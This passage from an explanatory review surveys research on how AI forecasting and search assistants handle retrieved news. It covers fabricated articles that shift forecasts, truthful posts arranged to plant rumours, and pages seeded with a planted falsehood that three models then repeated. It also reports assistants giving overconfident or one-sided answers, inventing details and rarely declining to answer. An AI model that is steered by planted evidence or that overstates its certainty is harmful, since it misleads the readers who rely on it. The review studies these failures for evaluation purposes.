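That upward shift accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. Subtracting a forecaster's average overestimate from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of that overestimate. Qwen's forecasts were 18 percentage points too high on average without retrieval and 34 points too high with it. Removing these overestimates would make the two Brier scores nearly equal, at about 0.127 without retrieval and 0.134 with it.

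The articles made both models better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. But the models seem to have treated coverage of a possibility as a sign that it would happen. Journalists write about companies that might go bankrupt and seldom about ones that probably won't, so the news is a skewed sample of what could happen.

Lu and Zhang wrote a prompt telling Qwen that most such questions resolve "no", that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence for it, and that speculative or single-source reports deserve scepticism. Together with a filter that kept fewer and more relevant articles, the prompt brought the score down to 0.184, a large improvement but still worse than Qwen's score without any articles. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The advice about "no" also suited these questions, and would make its forecasts worse on a set where most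 of the events happen.

Five fabricated articles per question moved forecasts in the intended direction by 13 to 23 percentage points more than five balanced articles did. The balanced articles gave both outcomes equal weight but still raised forecasts by 3 to 7 points. The same fabricated articles moved forecasts by about 21 points whether the publisher label named a major news agency or an obscure site, although larger models do rank sources by type in question-answering tests.

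Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be more sceptical. Their results show that real news can make a model's forecasts worse, but not that this happens with the assistants people use now.

### Forecasting each page separately

Showing the model one article at a time can stop its forecasts from rising with the number of articles. Lu and Zhang had Qwen make one forecast from each article and one without any article, then took the median. On genuine news, this improved Qwen's score from 0.250 to 0.222 (lower is better).

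A median ignores how many pages agree. If seven pages each justify a probability of 65%, the median is 65%. That is right if the pages are copies of one report, but much too low if they are independent reports, which together justify 98.7%. A median also gives no protection against a rumour that most of the pages repeat, because the median is then the rumour's figure.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a method that adds the evidence up instead. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it weren't. The ratio of the two ratings stood in for the ratio in Bayes' rule:

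log-odds after = log-odds before + α × (sum of the logs of the ratios)

When α is 1, every search counts as independent evidence. A smaller α discounts for overlap, much as the effective number of reports does, so ten searches count as 3.5 when α is 0.35.

On 80 questions, when the model rated each set of raw results without seeing the earlier ones, the best α was 0.05. The method worked best when it almost ignored the searches, and it barely improved on the starting forecasts. The best version gave the model summaries of the earlier evidence and used an α of 0.35. Its Brier score was about 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting forecasts. But a model that kept one running summary and revised its probability as it read scored 0.088. (These scores are converted from the index that Murphy reports.)

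Murphy chose α using the same 80 questions, which gave the adding-up method an advantage, but it still performed worse. Poor ratings could explain part of the heavy discount, along with overlap between searches. Separate forecasts may suit a weak model that more text would mislead, while a stronger one gains from reading the evidence together and detecting repetition.

### Whether models revise their forecasts sensibly

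A forecaster who follows a story for months has to judge which reports are new. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news updates, 1,613 pairs in all. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the combined forecast of at least 100 people. This measures whether the model reacted reasonably to the news, which the outcome alone can't show because a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong.

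The models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, changed their probabilities too little. They did better when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 8-billion-parameter model then matched the direction of the human forecast 49% of the time when given the latest update, but 44% when given every update since the start. A 7-billion-parameter model predicted "up" in 221 cases where the human forecast had not changed, and in 278 when given all the updates.

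This resembles the upward drift in Lu and Zhang's results, and the models may have been counting old news a second time. But the comparison is rough, because an automatic search chose the article for each update and the human forecasters may have already known what it reported.

### What search does for stronger models

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) offers the best reply to these findings. It tested eight models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search an archive of older news and Wikipedia pages, as well as web pages that another model had screened for later information. The table converts the published results to Brier scores.

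| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Search improved every model. In this set 62% of the events happened, so always forecasting 62% would have scored 0.236. The leading models did much better than that with search, whereas Lu and Zhang's small models did worse than they would have by always forecasting the base rate in their own set.

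Other 2026 tests had similar results. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events, and research tools improved the forecasts of all 12. Web search improved the overall score of all ten models in *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), and retrieval helped eight of the nine models in *Hindcast* (2026). So reading what people publish before an event, including speculation, usually improves a current model's forecast.

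Some of these tests removed part of the problem in advance. Ye and colleagues deleted duplicate articles and kept only questions with enough informative coverage. Wang and colleagues note that *Hindcast* favours questions its archive already answers, and their own archive search drops near-duplicates. An earlier run of their test had 232 questions as of March 2026 and allowed fewer searches. In that run, web search slightly worsened DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's Brier score, from 0.211 to 0.216.

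The gains also depend on whether there is anything new to find. Ye and colleagues scored forecasts with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, because many of their questions had several possible outcomes. From one forecast date to the next, scores improved by 0.071 when the most new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 when the least had. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), web access improved the scores of football forecasts from 0.535 to 0.512, but forecasting 2 hours before a match instead of 24 improved them by only 0.002. More articles had presumably appeared by then, but they may have added little evidence.

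Search can improve forecasts on average and still make some of them worse. Wang and colleagues counted a question as wrong when the models' average Brier score was above 0.25. Search corrected the forecasts on 41 questions and misled the models on 11, and another 76 were wrong with or without it. Search did not improve the average score on the 15 geopolitics questions, perhaps because the coverage was largely commentary and competing predictions. In Lee and colleagues' test, search made seven of the ten models worse on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched market prices on politics without search, but with search its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's. That result is based on 30 markets and has no margin of error. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, search improved the average score on politics.

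Wang and colleagues traced a case much like the device launch. Models had to estimate the chance that India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September. No model put the chance above 40% when it could search only the news archive, but four put it between 50% and 75% when they could search only the web. Two of those four cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement by the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The launch didn't happen. When the models could search both sources, only the two Qwen models stayed above 30%.

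Agreement among forecasters misled the models about Disney's live-action *Moana*. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that it would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, but it earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. The models were just as confident without search, so search didn't cause the error, but it returned the same consensus and so couldn't correct it. The forecasters had probably relied on much of the same data.

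Prediction markets are a tougher comparison than the base rate, provided the models can't see the prices. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that when models can see them, every model's forecasts converge on the crowd's without reliably beating them, so the test measures copying. With prices hidden, the leading models in Wang and colleagues' test roughly matched the market on 54 questions, but only when they could search. All 12 models in Ye and colleagues' test did worse than the market.

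### True posts that suggest a rumour

A model can also produce speculation itself by combining facts into a conclusion they don't establish. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* tested this with 1,090 rumours from six news events. The researchers selected and arranged truthful posts to suggest each rumour without stating it as fact. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

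In one case, posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't show that everyone counted was a hostage. The model made the mistake by connecting these two details, so discounting copies or distrusting a source would not have prevented it. Since the researchers chose the posts to mislead, the acceptance rates don't show how often ordinary search results have this effect.

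Accuracy improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models when a monitor checked whether any single post directly supported the claim. But forecasting often requires conclusions that no single report supports. When Wang and colleagues asked whether South Korea's central bank would leave interest rates unchanged in July 2026, models without search put the chance at 60% to 83%. Search found a split vote at the bank, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation. None of these announced the decision, but together they led every model to lower its estimate to 30% or less, and the bank raised rates.

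## What the finished answer tells the reader about its evidence

The fifth claim is that the finished answer hides how thin its evidence is. An assistant that has believed a forum user's guess, counted copies of it as further evidence and dropped the "maybe" still does little harm if its answer makes clear that the evidence is weak. But "The device ships in March", followed by three links, gives the reader no sign of that weakness.

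An answer can show four things about its evidence: how confident the assistant is, which pages it cites, whether those pages disagree, and whether any of them came from someone in a position to know. An assistant can get some of these right and others wrong. "The device may ship in March" expresses doubt but doesn't tell the reader that the maker has set no date. "Some sites say March and others say April" reports a disagreement but suggests that one group of sites is right. For the launch question, it would be most useful to tell the reader that no page from someone in a position to know gives a date. The main audits of finished answers concentrate on confidence, citations and disagreement.

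### Why links don't reveal a common origin

A link shows that a page contains a claim, but not where the page's author got it. Links to three gadget sites look the same whether three reporters each called a supplier or all three sites copied one forum post. A reader could open the pages and look for a credit to the forum, but a site that rewrote the post may not have included one.

Standard measures of citation quality don't detect the problem. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, define eight measures for auditing AI answers, five of them about sources and citations. Suppose an assistant states the March date and cites the forum post and all six rewrites. Three of the measures then come out as follows:

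citation accuracy = citations to pages that support the statement / all citations = 7/7 = 100%

citation thoroughness = citations to supporting pages / all the supporting citations it could have given = 7/7 = 100%

source necessity = fewest pages needed to support the same statements / all listed pages = 1/7 = 14%

Source necessity counts a page as unnecessary whenever another page supports the same statement, so independent reports and copies get the same low score. Articles by seven reporters who had each seen the maker's schedule would also score 14%. To tell independent reports from copies, the assistant would have to trace each page's claim to its origin and show the result next to the link.

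### Confidence and balance in two kinds of assistant

DeepTRACE also measures how sure an answer sounds and whether it presents only one side of a debate. It put 303 questions to nine public search assistants and deep research tools, and reports results as of 27 August 2025. The questions included 168 about debates listed on ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against. GPT-5 split each answer into statements, labelled each statement as for, against or neutral, and rated the tone of the whole answer from 1 to 5.

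Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains both a statement for and a statement against. They count it as overconfident if it is one-sided and its tone scores 5. They combined the two because it is hard to decide how confident an answer should sound, but easier to fault one that sounds certain while presenting only one side.

| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Statements that no listed source supports |
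|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |

Deep research mode doesn't reliably show readers more about the evidence than search mode does. GPT-5's deep research mode supported its statements far better than its search mode did and was somewhat less one-sided, but it was overconfident almost as often. Perplexity's search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions and sounded very confident in over 90%, so most of its answers were overconfident. Its deep research mode was rarely overconfident, but the sources it listed supported almost none of its statements.

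Copilot's results show most clearly that an answer can sound cautious and still omit disagreement. None of its one-sided answers had the most confident tone, so it never counted as overconfident, yet it left out one side 95% of the time. Readers would have noticed some caution in those answers without learning the reason for it.

The one-sidedness figures may partly reflect the questions, which were often leading. An assistant that simply answers "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" as asked will sound one-sided. Some debates are also lopsided, so a fair answer would mostly favour one side. Four of GPT-5's deep research scores are exactly 87.5% or 12.5%, which is an odd coincidence for averages over many answers and a reason not to rely on the exact values. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with people about whether a source supported a statement (a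 correlation of 0.62), and somewhat better about tone (0.72).

### Support for claims in AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues, whose audit of AI Overviews found fairly well-rated sources, also checked whether the cited pages supported the Overviews' claims. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 small factual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. They did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

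That makes 11.0% of the claims unsupported, which is probably an overestimate. The researchers couldn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the software collected them. The model that did the comparison was reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98, and the other two overstated the support for the Overview.

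A careful reader would not accept some of the 89% of claims that passed. For example, the checker rated the 10:30 p.m. finish for the 2026 Oscars as vaguely supported, although no cited page gave an end time for that year.

The 1.4% is the best direct evidence on hidden disagreement. For example, an Overview gave 2024 as the year of Dan Levy's first feature film as a director, *Good Grief*, while its own sources were split between 2023 and 2024. Although 1.4% is a small share of all claims, the audit could count a disagreement only if Google had cited pages on both sides. It would miss a case where an Overview cited seven sites that gave March as the date but left out the maker's notice, because the cited sources would all agree.

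Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and support for claims are largely independent, though they don't give a correlation. Their breakdown by topic suggests a weak link. The five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business, and hobbies) all had slightly better-rated sources than average. This comparison is rough because claims on topics with live data, such as school closures, were less well supported for reasons unrelated to the sources.

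If whether a cited page supports a claim is independent of whether the page is reliable, a reader who clicks the link and finds the claim there learns nothing about the page's reliability. Suppose the page supports the claim 89% of the time when its author knew the answer, and also 89% of the time when its author was guessing. Finding the claim there then doesn't change the odds that the author knew. Independence also means that improving one doesn't improve the other. Google could still misreport one claim in nine after replacing every gadget site with a national newspaper, and it could still pass on guesses even if it reported every page perfectly.

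Journalists who assessed assistants by hand found more problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU and BBC name sourcing as the biggest cause, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for much of that, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others was below 25%. In its press release, the EBU (2025) adds that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information.

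The sourcing problems include attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it, which a reader can catch by following the link. Some answers also presented opinion or satire as fact, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. Following the link is less likely to expose this error, because the words do appear in the source. These results are for 2025 products, which were already improving. On questions about BBC content, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

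### When the sources disagree

Reporting a disagreement can be right or misleading, depending on why the pages differ. Cattan and colleagues sorted their 458 questions by how the search results related to one another and specified how an answer should treat each case. The table shows the percentage of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, that handled the sources as specified under each of three prompts.

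| How the pages relate | Questions | What the answer should do | Plain prompt | Model first identifies the relation | Model is told the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| They differ but are compatible | 115 | Combine them, without presenting a debate | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Describe the debate neutrally | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
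| Some pages are out of date (62) or wrong (5) | 67 | Use the current, reliable information | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |

With a plain prompt, the model handled real disputes badly. When the pages conflicted on a question such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, it tended to give one view or lean heavily towards one. Making it identify the kind of conflict before answering doubled its score on disputes, which suggests that it could detect the disagreement but didn't report it by default. Identifying the kind of conflict was still hard, and the best model tested did so correctly for 65.3% of the questions.

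The launch rumour fits none of these categories well. The labelling rules don't treat a page as a source of conflict if it is on topic but doesn't answer the question. The maker's notice gives no date, so a strict reader could set it aside, find that every remaining page says March, and label the pages as agreeing. The recommended response would then be a direct answer with no added doubt. If the notice counts as an answer, the pages that say March would be classed as wrong, and the recommended response would be to ignore them. The scheme has no category for a question that every page answers even though nobody knows the answer. The researchers also removed 18 questions for which Google found no relevant pages, so their test doesn't show what a model does when a search finds nothing relevant.

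An answer can also omit a disagreement that the assistant never found. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026), Li, Padman and Krishnan took 1,115 questions from transplant patients and had a model answer each one from 102 handbooks that American hospitals give to patients, using one handbook at a time. They then had the model compare the answers in pairs. In 79% of the pairs, at least one handbook didn't cover the question. Of the remaining 1.2 million pairs, 75.4% gave compatible advice with different details, and 12.9% differed in a way that could change what a patient did, such as whether to start exercise 6 weeks or 8 to 12 weeks after surgery. Fewer than 0.1% flatly contradicted each other.

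The exact figure of 12.9% is uncertain because the model comparing the answers was least reliable at separating a difference in detail from a difference in advice. The researchers also supplied one handbook at a time, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a public assistant has this problem. It does show how a well-cited answer can depend on which page the assistant retrieves. A patient who is told to wait 6 weeks, with a correct citation, has no reason to suspect that another hospital's handbook gives a longer wait. Hospitals can reasonably follow different rules, so neither handbook has to be wrong, but the patient needs to know which hospital's rule the answer gives.

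### Declining to answer

An assistant that finds only guesses about a date can say "The maker hasn't announced one," which is a complete and useful answer.

In the EBU study, assistants declined to answer fewer than 1% of the questions, according to Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference. Most of those questions had good answers, so a low refusal rate is not a fault in itself. But when testers at Radio France asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, an assistant answered that it was Francis, even though he had died and Leo XIV had been Pope for weeks.

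*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites 2025 research which found that leading models almost never decline to answer when they should, and that training models to reason makes the problem worse. A model that won't make up a date may still repeat one that somebody else made up. In the SMeL Test, GPT-4o almost always repeated the answer from a 4chan page when no other page had one.

An assistant also needs to search well enough to justify declining to answer. Li and colleagues told their model to reply "not addressed" when a handbook didn't cover a question, and it gave that reply to 74% of questions for the average handbook. In an earlier run with weaker retrieval and a smaller model, the rate was 13.6 percentage points higher. Presumably, at least some of those earlier replies came from failing to find the right passage. So an assistant that has run two quick searches can usually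 say only that it found no informed source, not that no informed source gives a date.

### Cross-checking by several models

Whether asking several models the same question yields independent opinions depends on what the models have read. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Mohanty, Patel and colleagues gave the same five pages to three models from different companies. When all the pages supported a planted falsehood, the models' agreement averaged 0.96 on a scale where 1 is unanimity, and their joint answer was the false one 99% of the time. With clean pages, agreement was 0.94, so a reader who saw only the level of agreement could not have told the two situations apart.

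Like the gadget writers, models that rely on the same pages share those pages' errors, even if their developers trained them differently.

A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer medical exam questions eight times each. On the MedQA question set, the eight answers were unanimous from the start for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Eight answers from one model share the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight doctors.

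The researchers' remedy is to have the model search for evidence supporting a different answer, read the results, and answer the question eight more times. Depending on the question set, this changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the unanimous answers that were wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of those that were right. The new evidence caused these changes. On MedQA, telling the model to argue for a different answer without giving it anything to read changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

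A changed answer is much stronger evidence that the original was wrong than an unchanged answer is that it was right. When the researchers supplied the opposing evidence with a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the wrong MedQA answers and 3.6% of the right ones changed, or about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. An answer that changed therefore had a 34% chance of having been wrong, compared with 13.4% for all answers before the test. Unchanged answers still had a 12.4% chance of being wrong, only slightly lower than before.

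Wang and colleagues also compared the reasons behind unanimous answers, expecting reasons that supported one another to indicate real knowledge. The comparison separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.587, where 0.5 is chance). On the web, this test could mislead because six rewrites of one post will all give the same reason.

Together, the two signals were good enough to determine when the model should stay silent. The researchers used half of the questions to set a threshold, aiming for errors in fewer than 15% of the answers given. The model then answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. With more questions to set the threshold, it could answer 89%. But the guarantee on the error rate assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which is reasonable for medical exams and much less so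 for rumours about products that don't exist yet.

For the launch date, a search for opposing evidence has an advantage over a second opinion, because searching for "device launch date not announced" could find the maker's notice even if the first search had missed it. Such a search would help less if no informed page existed on the question, because it would find nothing to contradict the rumour.

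### What readers do with links and hedges

All this matters only if readers respond to what an answer shows them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

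Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. But both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own final answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

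This is good evidence for giving links, which can protect readers from a wrong answer if the linked pages contradict it or fail to support it. But if an assistant has accurately repeated a guess from a page, the page will support the answer, and a reader who checks may end up more confident than one who doesn't. The experiment didn't test that situation separately.

Fewer people may check the sources outside an experiment. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI search in which participants rarely clicked on the sources, and Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Expertise protects people only partly, as in a randomised trial that Wang and colleagues cite. Doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, although they had training in AI and were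 free to ignore the suggestions.

Earlier experiments tried highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer or adding phrases that express doubt. According to Kim and colleagues, some of these approaches help people rely on a model appropriately and others don't. A hedge can help only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If it puts "may" in all 100, the word doesn't help the reader tell which ones are wrong. If it instead hedges 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones, 47% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the unhedged ones. The reader then knows which 17 answers to check. Hedging more of the right answers would make the hedges less informative.

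When Cattan and colleagues examined Gemini's failures, they found that it often hedged needlessly, expressing uncertainty or listing several possible answers when the pages agreed or when some were merely out of date. Making it look for conflicts first improved its handling of disputed questions by 37.1 points but worsened its handling of settled ones by 3.7. If every question is either disputed or settled, and both kinds of failure are equally bad, the extra step is worthwhile when more than about 9% of questions are disputed. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so their collection can't show whether disputes are that common in ordinary searches.
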